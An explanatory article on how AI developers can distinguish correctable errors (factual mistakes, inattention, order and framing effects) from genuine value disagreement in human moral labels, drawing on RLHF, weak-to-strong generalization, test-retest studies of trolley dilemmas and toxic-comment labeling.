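# Correctable errors and genuine value disagreement in human moral labels

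## Labeler errors and value disagreement: definitions and a worked scenario

A moral label is a person's recorded verdict on whether an action, a text or an AI system's answer is morally acceptable, or on which of two answers is better. The person giving the verdict is called a labeler, or an "annotator" in language technology research. AI developers use these labels to train and test their models, but labelers often disagree about the same item. Some disagreements come from mistakes the labelers would want to correct, such as a wrong fact or a lapse of attention, and others come from differences in what people care about. Developers want their models to avoid repeating the mistakes, but where people's values differ, it is unclear what answer would be better than theirs.

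### How developers use moral labels

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) break it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, a language model produces answers and people judge them, usually by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Labelers take no part in this last step, so a mistake the reward model has learned can pass into the finished assistant.

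Casper and colleagues write a label as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the item, H is the human who judges it and ε is random noise. H stands for one person with one consistent set of desires. Developers who fit a single reward model to many labelers therefore treat the differences between them as noise, and the majority's judgment prevails on contested items. Agreement among labelers, or between labelers and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three projects that Casper and colleagues cite.

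To give a moral label, a labeler has to read the item correctly, know the relevant facts, apply the same standard to every item, and weigh competing considerations. Models may soon do parts of this better than the people who train them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, reviewed earlier comparisons between language models and crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The models matched or beat the crowdworkers on many fairly objective labeling tasks but were less reliable on subjective ones. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Two of them reported that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than humans, but that the errors were harder to explain. In a 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, human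 evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. None of this evidence concerns the weighing of competing considerations, and it is much less clear what being better at that would mean.

### Four correctable errors

A correctable error is a label that the labeler would withdraw, by their own standards, if someone pointed out a fact, a slip or an irrelevant influence. Four forms recur in research on moral judgment and labeling.

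A labeler makes a factual mistake when their verdict depends on a false belief. For example, a labeler might approve an AI answer about painkillers because they think the suggested dose is harmless, when it would damage the liver. They want the same thing from the answer as everyone else but are wrong about the dose.

In cases of inattention, the labeler has the information but fails to take it in, or presses the wrong key. Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described good-faith lapses, which they blamed on fatigue and on shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords.

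An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the sequence of items. A labeler who has just condemned an armed robbery might not condemn a shoplifting case that they would have condemned if it had come first. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by different wording of the same facts, as when a labeler approves an operation that 90 of 100 patients survive but rejects one that kills 10 of 100.

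Any of these errors can be random or systematic. A random error follows no learnable pattern, like a slip of the finger. A systematic error recurs for items of a certain kind. For example, a false belief about a drug causes errors whenever the drug comes up. Inattention usually produces random errors, but the keyword shortcut causes errors in the same direction each time the keyword appears. As Casper and colleagues note, mistakes can also be correlated across labelers. Collecting more labels for each item then does little to remove them.

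### Value disagreement and underspecified items

A value disagreement is a difference in labels that remains when the labelers share the facts, pay full attention and are not swayed by irrelevant influences. The idea owes much to the philosopher Charles Stevenson, who in the 1940s distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would work, which evidence can settle. Or they may agree that each of two treatments would cure a different disease, but have money for only one and disagree about which disease to tackle, which more evidence about the treatments would not settle.

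Most real disputes mix the two. In Stevenson's example of a union and a company arguing over wages, the parties want different things and also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen. Agreeing on the figures might or might not bring them closer. Stevenson was an emotivist, who thought that moral words mainly express attitudes, but a person who believes in moral facts can use his distinction just as well.

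Labelers can disagree about an item even when they share the same values and none of them has made a mistake. This happens when the item is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the verdict depends on, and each labeler fills the gap differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that the people it targeted now use for themselves. Whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it, but the labeler sees only the text. Harvey and colleagues call it ambiguity when the instructions lack the needed information and impossibility when the item lacks it. They separate the two because ambiguity can be fixed with better instructions, while impossibility requires adding the information to the item or dropping the item.

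Harvey and colleagues also have a category of error, but they define it as a failure to follow instructions. A labeler can follow every instruction and still make a correctable error by believing something false, or ignore an instruction out of conviction without making a correctable error. Confusing the categories also harms labelers. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who took low agreement on an item as a sign of bad work, rejected large numbers of labelers and declined to pay them, although widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was badly specified.

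The amount of disagreement from each source varies with the task. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators answered several questions about each comment and then reviewed their differences. Before any errors were corrected, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After correction, agreement was at least 72% on every question, counting different answers as agreement if annotators accepted them as equally right. The annotators attributed most of the remaining disagreement to subjectivity, usually a different reading of the comment. Sandri and colleagues, whose 2023 scheme is summarized in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement over offensive language, ahead of sloppiness, ambiguity and missing information.

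### The own-standards test

Researchers cannot separate errors from values by studying the labels alone, because the same verdicts fit many different combinations of the two. In the own-standards test, a researcher goes back to the labeler, shows them the overlooked fact, the slip or the other wording, and lets them decide whether to change the label. A label they withdraw was a correctable error, and a label they keep counts as an expression of their values, at least until someone finds another fact or influence to show them. The labeler also decides which influences are irrelevant. For example, they may reply that an earlier item in the sequence reminded them of something important, in which case the order of the items helped their judgment.

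Decision theorists use a similar test. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa uses a definition from his 2001 work with Schmeidler, under which behavior is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it when shown an analysis of it. That analysis adds no new factual information, but the test for moral labels has to allow new facts, or it would miss every factual mistake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran such a test in a laboratory. They gave people an incentive to state which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the person had endorsed, the experimenters let them reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. The procedure can also be applied to moral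 labels, because it checks people's choices against rules they endorsed themselves. However, lotteries are very different from moral verdicts, and few labelers could list the moral rules they wish to follow.

The test has a weakness that carries over to moral labels. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that experiments of this type involve some "education" or "preaching", because the researcher explains a rule and then points out a breach of it. People may give way because they have guessed what the researcher wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design offers some protection, since participants could revise their endorsement of the rule as well as their choice. The 2026 working paper also considers the possibility that some people break the rules deliberately and think it rational to do so. A researcher who applies the test to moral labels also needs to let labelers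 consider a correction and reject it.

### Five labelers and two loaves

Suppose labelers read the following item. *A bakery throws away its unsold loaves every evening, and the owner has told the staff not to take any. At closing time Priya takes two loaves, one day past their best-before date, and gives them to a neighbor who is short of money.* The item's author recorded "acceptable" as the right answer. Five labelers disagree, each for a different reason.

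| Labeler | Reason for "unacceptable" | What would change the label | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | She skips the word "unsold" and thinks Priya took bread that the shop could still sell | Reading the first sentence again | Inattention |
| Ben | He believes that bread past its best-before date is unsafe | Learning that a best-before date concerns quality, and a use-by date safety | Factual mistake |
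| Carla | Her copy reads "takes two loaves without paying"; another version reads "saves two loaves from the bin" | Seeing both versions side by side | Framing effect |
| Dev | The item leaves out whether the neighbor knew the bread's age, and he assumes that Priya hid it | Learning that Priya told the neighbor | Underspecified item |
| Elif | She thinks staff should respect an owner's rule about his own goods, even if bread goes to waste | No missing fact; only a change in how she weighs the rule against the waste | Value disagreement |

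A developer who looked only at agreement might take the five matching labels for a reliable verdict. Harvey and colleagues warn against this inference because people can agree while sharing a misunderstanding, and these five labelers agree without having even a misunderstanding in common.

Ana's and Ben's cases are simple, provided that nothing else in the item bothers them. If Ben learns what the date means and still answers "unacceptable", now because of the owner's rule, then he did hold a false belief, but his verdict didn't depend on it. Carla's case is harder. Both wordings are true of the same event, so seeing them together shows her that she would have given two answers to the same question, but not which one to drop. She may settle on "acceptable", or she may decide that "without paying" drew her attention to what matters most to her, in which case the label she would have given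 under the friendlier wording was the error.

Dev has nothing to withdraw. He finds the act acceptable if Priya told the neighbor how old the bread was, but not if she hid it, and these views are consistent. The remedy is to rewrite the item or split it in two.

Elif has read every word, knows about best-before dates, and gives the same answer under either wording and whether or not the neighbor knew. Her label passes the own-standards test, and we assume the author's does too. His "acceptable" was a moral label like the other five, and the fact that he wrote the answer key gives it no special authority.

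### Where the test runs out

The analysis before Elif's case doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. Ben's label counts as an error because of a fact about bread and his own unwillingness to condemn anyone on the basis of a false belief. A moral realist, who holds that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can accept that. So can the philosopher Simon Blackburn, whose quasi-realism starts from the idea that moral judgments are attitudes and tries to justify talk of moral truth and error. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) describes how Blackburn explains the thought "I might be wrong". People who have it are worried that their opinion is due to a defect in something they admire, such as information, sensitivity or imagination. This is very nearly the own-standards test applied to oneself.

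The philosopher Andy Egan argued that this account fails for beliefs he called stable. A belief is stable if its holder would keep it through every change in themselves that they would consider an improvement. If Elif's view is stable, and she knows it, Blackburn seems unable to explain how she could still wonder whether she is wrong. Egan took this to refute quasi-realism. Ridge thinks a quasi-realist can answer him, and argues that Egan conflates what could happen to a belief with what would happen to it.

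Ridge's paper also shows that the phrase "own standards" is ambiguous. A series of changes might count as improvements by the standards a person holds now, those they hold at each step, or those they end up with. Ridge prefers the step-by-step reading. A ten-minute review of a label can draw only on the labeler's present standards, or something close to them. A year of argument might change those standards, and Elif might then give up her label for reasons that would not have persuaded her at the start. Surviving a short review is therefore a weaker test of a label than stability in Egan's sense.

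If Elif's label and the author's both remain after errors are corrected, a developer who needs a single verdict on Priya can't get one by correcting errors. The developer can maintain that Elif is wrong, but that is a further moral judgment, and defending it as more than one person's opinion requires some view of what makes moral judgments true. Or the developer can leave truth aside and adopt a rule, such as majority vote, for turning many people's verdicts into one decision, which is a matter of social choice. Ordinary RLHF already amounts to such a rule, since the majority wins by default. A model asked only for its opinion can postpone the decision by describing both positions, but an assistant that manages the bakery's stock has to either let staff take the bread or stop them.

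### Weak supervisor, strong student

The same gap appears in experiments on whether a model can outperform its labelers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI project, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models did not yet exist, so they used a small model in place of the human. Their method has three steps.

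1. They train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples, on which it makes mistakes. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They train a much more capable model on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the capable model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

The student might simply learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped for something else: a capable model may already know how to do the task from its earlier training on large amounts of text, so that the weak labels need only draw out that ability. Weak-to-strong generalization is their name for a student that ends up more accurate than its supervisor. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

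PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 70% of test items, the student on 80% and the ceiling model on 90%, then PGR = (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 50%, meaning the student has closed half of the gap. A PGR of 0% means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it is as accurate as the ceiling model despite the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with the simplest training, and *Trust Functions* (2026) reports students close to the ceiling in world knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles.

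Those subjects have an answer key, and PGR cannot be computed without one. Each of the three percentages measures how often a model's answers match the correct labels, and the ceiling model is also trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues concede that nobody will have such labels for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. Value disagreement raises a separate difficulty because it leaves more than one candidate set of correct labels.

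Suppose the test has 100 items. On 90 of them everyone agrees after reflection. The other 10 resemble Elif's case, with two groups holding opposite verdicts that survive the own-standards test. The supervisor and the student each get 70 of the 90 agreed items right. On the 10 contested items, the student always gives group A's verdict and the supervisor always gives group B's. By group A's key, the supervisor scores 70% and the student 80%, and with a ceiling of 90% the PGR is the same 50% as before. By group B's key, the supervisor scores 80% and the student 70%. If a model trained on group B's labels also reaches 90%, the same student answers give a PGR of (70 − 80) / (90 − 80) = −100%.

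## Asking the same people twice: sacrificial dilemmas and toxic comments

Going back to each labeler for the own-standards test is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to show people the same item again once they have had time to forget their answer. If a labeler calls an act acceptable one week and unacceptable the next, having learned nothing in between, the two verdicts cannot both be right, and one of them may be a correctable error. Test-retest reliability measures how closely the same people's answers agree on two occasions. Psychologists usually report it as a correlation, r, which is 1 when the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly and 0 when they don't predict them at all.

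### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, ran such a test with sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people only by causing the death of another. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and asked whether the character in each of six dilemmas should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") through 4 ("neither") to 7 ("definitely should not do it").

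The participants judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, and a third time after another six to eight days. Between the first two waves, the researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize, but they kept each person's dilemmas in the same order. Any effect of the order could therefore recur and would not show up as a change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong removed people who failed an attention check, which left 288 for the comparison between the first two waves.

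| Dilemma | Correlation (r) | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | .66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average on a scale from 1 to 7. In 14% of cases people reversed their judgment from "should" to "should not" or vice versa, moving 3.6 points on average. In roughly another 11% of cases people moved onto or off the midpoint.

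For moral labels, the reversal rate is more useful than the correlation because a label usually records one of two verdicts. The two measures can also rank dilemmas differently. People reversed least often on Transplant, yet its correlation is among the lowest, probably because most people rated it similarly and a correlation depends on differences between people. Psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian, a person who judges acts by their total consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later.

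Helzer and colleagues had reported the same overall correlation, .66, in 2017. They asked people for yes-or-no verdicts on the same five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. They correlated each person's average across the five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations. Momentary errors partly cancel out in an average, so the matching figures do not show that people in the two studies were equally consistent on single dilemmas.

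Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their figure with earlier results for other moral tests and found nothing exceptional about it, even though verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas might be unusually unstable because the dilemmas pit strong moral concerns against each other. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements, had test-retest correlations from .46 to .82 in two studies. The comparison is loose because those studies used other scales and often longer delays.

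### Did people change their minds for reasons?

A reversal is not an error if the labeler reconsidered the case and found a good reason to change their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in the third wave, which 241 attentive participants completed.

They first checked whether the changes lasted. Someone persuaded by a reason should normally stay persuaded, but people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two waves had odds about five times higher than others of reversing on it again. The overall reversal rate hardly fell, from 14% to 12%.

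They also measured how reflective the participants were, expecting people who enjoy thinking and readily revise their opinions to change their verdicts more often. Scores on a scale of open-minded thinking did not predict changes. People who said they enjoyed mental effort tended to reverse their verdicts more often, and people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers tended to reverse them less often. Both associations were weak, and the mental-effort scale was unreliable in this sample.

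Almost half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. This 16% accounted for 17% of the shifts between the first two waves and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings only about as often as everyone else.

The evidence on reasons is therefore negative but indirect. People are poor at reporting what caused their own judgments, and nobody showed the participants their two answers together and asked which one they stood by. Without that step, a researcher can tell that a verdict is unstable but not which answer the labeler would withdraw. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against their verdicts between waves, which would test the effect of reasons directly.

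Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their opinions, their later ratings should have been more extreme, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the scale went in that direction. Passing circumstances, such as mood, tiredness or the company of other people, might explain the changes, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test this.

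### Inattention

Some reversals may come from people who were barely reading. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked for this with a question whose text tells the reader how to respond, so anyone who skims it answers wrongly. In the first wave, 67 of 461 people failed (15%) and were excluded. Of the 356 who returned for the second wave, 68 failed (19%), although they had passed a week earlier. In the third wave, 21 of 262 failed after passing twice. Some people who pass one attention check fail a later one, so a developer can't get rid of inattention by screening labelers only once.

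Because of the exclusions, the 14% reversal rate applies to fairly attentive people. Labelers who aren't checked for attention probably reverse more often. But someone can pass one check without reading all six dilemmas carefully, so inattention may still explain some of the remaining reversals.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count lapses of attention as noise even in tasks where labelers draw on their own beliefs. They reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because some answers are slips. To reduce such errors, they recommend practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies. They also warn against forcing agreement through elaborate rules. They cite researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked so hard for agreement on how violent television programs were that a show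 of comic home videos ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Inattention could also cause systematic errors by pushing verdicts in one direction. In Joshua Greene's dual-process model of moral judgment, quick, effortless thinking tends to produce verdicts based on rights and duties, while slow, deliberate thinking tends to favor saving the greater number. If the model is right, labelers who hurry should condemn sacrifices that they would accept after careful thought.

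*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas, with 14,003 participants, that could test this prediction. Some experimenters occupied people's minds with a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots or counting the prime numbers in a spoken list. Others tired people out beforehand, for example by depriving them of sleep, or set short time limits. The rest encouraged people to think carefully or to trust their intuition.

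The combined effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant in dilemmas where the character harms the victim personally, which many researchers consider the best test of the model.

On this evidence, time pressure and distraction do not reliably shift verdicts on dilemmas in one direction. The finding is weaker evidence on whether they make verdicts more erratic, because individual answers can vary more without changing the average. Many of the studies also did not check whether the distraction had worked.

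### How much disagreement could slips explain?

Unstable verdicts can make labelers look more or less divided than they are. Suppose that 60% of labelers call an act acceptable and 40% call it unacceptable, and that 14% would reverse their verdict a week later, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. For simplicity, this example ignores ratings at the midpoint. The size of the effect depends on which labelers reverse, and two simple models give slightly different answers.

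In the equal-slips model, every labeler has one settled answer and gives the opposite one by accident at the same rate, s. A labeler reverses when they slip on exactly one of the two occasions, so

2s(1 − s) = 0.14, which gives s ≈ 0.076.

Everyone slips about 7.6% of the time. If p is the share whose settled answer is "acceptable", then the observed 60% consists of members of that group who did not slip and members of the other group who did:

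0.60 = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, which gives p ≈ 0.62.

The settled split is about 62 to 38.

In the random-responders model, some labelers answer at random with even odds each time, and the rest never change their answers. Random responders reverse half the time, so they must make up 28% of labelers to produce a 14% reversal rate. They add 14 percentage points to each side. Without them, 46 points of "acceptable" and 26 points of "unacceptable" remain, so the stable labelers split about 64 to 36.

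A large minority remains under either model, and the settled split is more lopsided than the observed one because random answers pull every split toward 50/50. Slips matter far more on items where nearly everyone agrees. If 90% of labels are "acceptable", then under the equal-slips model the settled share is about 97%, and roughly three in four of the dissenting labels are accidents. The random-responders model cannot produce such an item, because random responders alone would produce 14% dissent.

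The models predict very different distributions of reversals across people. If everyone is equally likely to slip, most people should reverse on one or two dilemmas or none. If a fixed group answers every dilemma at random, most people should never reverse and a few should reverse many times. The table compares Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's counts with these predictions, which assume that what happens on one dilemma does not affect another.

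| Dilemmas on which a person reversed | Observed | Equal slips | Random responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% | 72% |
| One | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Two | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Three | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Four or more | 1% | under 1% | 10% |

The data clearly support the view that people were equally likely to slip, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also conclude that many people each changed their answers on a few dilemmas. Slightly more people than this view predicts never reversed, which suggests that some are a little steadier than others. The attention checks may also have removed people who answer at random before the count, so a pool of unscreened labelers could contain more of them.

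Another explanation that fits these counts equally well is that each person might have firm answers to most dilemmas but be undecided about one or two, which vary from person to person. The difference matters for the own-standards test because a labeler who slipped would withdraw the label and return to a considered answer, which an undecided labeler doesn't have.

The third wave does not distinguish between these explanations either. Both predict that about half of the people who had reversed on a dilemma would reverse on it again, compared with about 8% of the others, so the odds of reversing would be about eleven times higher for the first group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong estimated that the odds were five times higher. Their statistical model also allows for differences between people and between dilemmas, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is still consistent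 with some lasting changes of mind.

### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to toxic comments, using a method designed for AI training data. Automatic classifiers for online abuse score well in tests, yet users often object to their decisions. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the usual test, which compares the classifier with the majority label for each comment and so ignores everyone in the minority.

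Gordon and colleagues propose comparing it instead with each labeler's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same item attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers. Nobody can observe primary labels directly, so the researchers estimate their distribution in four steps.

1. They find comments that the same person labeled twice and count how often the two labels differ. If this happens at rate d, the slip rate is s = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2, which is the equal-slips formula solved for s. Few labelers saw a comment more than once, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments on which the labels split to a similar degree and calculate one slip rate for each pool.
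2. They correct the split on each comment. With two possible labels, they subtract s from each label's share, treat any negative result as zero, and divide by 1 − 2s.
3. They draw new labels at random from the corrected split, at least ten for each comment, and use these as the test set.
4. They score the classifier against every one of the new labels, so that it gains or loses credit in proportion to how many people would agree with it.

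Gordon and colleagues demonstrate the method on 1.8 million online comments published by Google's Jigsaw unit, a collection that includes 100,696 repeated labels. On comments that about six in ten people called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. For a comment that six people call toxic and four do not, an estimated 54% of the labels are primary labels of "toxic", 28% are primary labels of "not toxic", and 18% are slips. With the slips removed, the split is about 65 to 35.

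They then tested a classifier built on a popular design from a public competition that used these comments. They scored it by ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier scored .973 against the majority labels but .726 against the estimated primary labels. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it caught, fell from .827 to .499.

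Better training could barely raise that score. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority verdict would score only .734, because when people disagree about a comment, any single verdict contradicts some of them.

The same calculation indicates how much of the disagreement comes from slips. The imaginary classifier scores .697 against the raw labels and .734 once the slips are removed, which closes only about an eighth of the distance to a perfect score. For a dataset on adult content in web pages, the correction raised its accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%. On two tasks with clearer answers, recognizing objects in photographs and choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, its accuracy was above 90% even before correction.

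Gordon and colleagues checked their estimates on 577 comments that some people had labeled three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the true primary label. The correction moved the ROC AUC about 36% closer to its value under those answers and accuracy 27% closer, so much of the distortion from slips remains.

Many datasets contain no repeated labels. For these, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's label from the labels of similar people, as recommender systems do with film ratings, and treat a label as a slip when it differs from the prediction. On the adult-content data, where they could try both approaches, this gave a slip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated labels. They acknowledge that the technique works poorly for steady opinions that no group shares. This is a serious fault with moral labels, because an unusual view counts as noise even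 if the person would never withdraw it.

Even with many repeated labels, a primary label is only a person's most frequent answer, which may not be the one they would endorse on reflection. Ben, the labeler who thought that bread past its best-before date was unsafe, would give the same mistaken label every time, and the method would record it as his stable opinion. Gordon and colleagues also point out that some labelers might accept either verdict on a borderline comment, in which case a classifier that gives their less frequent answer is not really wrong.

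### How often labelers contradict themselves

Few other projects could use Gordon and colleagues' method, because researchers seldom ask labelers to label the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, or how often labelers agree with themselves. More than half of those concerned machine translation, and only one concerned abusive language. Most repeated the items within the same session, when labelers might still remember their answers. Two papers compared different intervals, and both found that labelers were less consistent after longer ones.

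Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks, including whether a text was offensive, and then label the same items again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% for offensiveness. An earlier study of hate speech, which Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) describe in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, found 74.5%. Individual rates in the newer experiment ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, which again suggests that inconsistency is spread fairly evenly across people.

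Two different labelers agreed on offensiveness 68.3% of the time, only about six percentage points less often than a labeler agreed with themselves. If everyone had the same settled view and slipped equally often, the two figures would be the same. Slips could therefore account for most of the disagreement between these labelers, which is very different from what Gordon and colleagues report for toxic comments.

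Timing may be part of the explanation. The repeated labels in the toxicity data came partly from attention checks, and if people remembered their earlier answers, the estimated slip rate would be too low and stable disagreement would look larger than it is. The choice of texts may matter too. Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which earlier labelers had split, and some of those splits were probably accidents that a new group would not repeat. Their figures are also rough because they come from 16 people and 50 texts.

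The comparisons between AI answers used in RLHF are similarly unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were least consistent where they had originally called one answer only "slightly better". The project then tested its models only on the "much better" judgments, which makes the test more reliable but excludes the close calls, where a model's judgment would matter most.

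*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines repeated ratings in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. The paper attributes only one of the inconsistent cases it examined to an unstable preference. It also notes that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely contain a second rating of the same answer by the same person, so this check is seldom possible on them.

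People can be much more consistent when the question is easier. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. They later saw some pairs again in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the old one. This standard is lenient, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong would count a one-point move as a changed rating.

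Slips may also follow patterns that the equal-slips model leaves out. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and name each episode's role in the story, then repeat the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the divisions in similar places each time but often changed the names. In two of the myths, the same role began one step earlier or later than before more often than chance would produce. The labels were not moral, and the only expert had also designed the scheme. Still, if a labeler's changes follow a pattern, a formula that treats them as independent accidents will give the wrong number of changes.

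Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had hoped that repeated labels could do more than measure slips. They proposed sorting items by how much labelers agree with each other and how much they agree with themselves when they label an item again. An item on which people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers would reflect different perspectives. If they also change their own answers, the item would be ambiguous or difficult, or the labeling poor.

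To test the scheme, Abercrombie and colleagues asked two researchers in language technology to mark each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, and on one of the tasks they agreed hardly more often than chance. The final labels, settled by discussion with a third person, showed no significant relation to either measure of agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the experiment failed to validate the scheme.

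Part of the problem is the scheme itself, because people stick to their answers for reasons other than their values. Ben would repeat his label because he still holds his false belief, and Dev would repeat his because he fills the same gap in the story the same way each time. The scheme would count both as people with a different perspective, alongside Elif, though only her label rests on what she values.

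## Order and framing effects on moral judgments

To find out whether the order or wording of items influences moral verdicts, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the same items. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in values, knowledge and attentiveness, so if one group says "wrong" much more often than the other, the order or wording must be the cause. Retesting people with the same items in the same order cannot reveal this influence.

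### Philosophers and runaway trolleys

Most early experiments of this kind tested people with no training in philosophy. Some philosophers responded that findings about laypeople do not show that trained philosophers judge just as badly. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this "expertise defense".

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases in random order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. One pair, Switch and Push, came from the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, a version of the footbridge dilemma, someone shoves a person into the vehicle's path. The two acts got the same rating from 54% of philosophers who saw Switch first and 73% of those who saw Push first.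 The figures for other academics were 55% and 71%.

The participants then considered the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Among the philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The order of the cases seemed to have affected their endorsement of the principle as well as their verdicts on the cases.

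Some of these philosophers may not have known the cases well or may have answered hastily. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment that recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor onto the track. The scale ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 meaning "neither good nor bad".

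| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

On average, people who judged Switch first rated diverting the vehicle as mildly good, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it as very slightly bad. Ratings of Push hardly changed with the order. As a result, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else, and the samples were large enough that Schwitzgebel and Cushman would almost certainly have detected even a small difference in the size of the effect.

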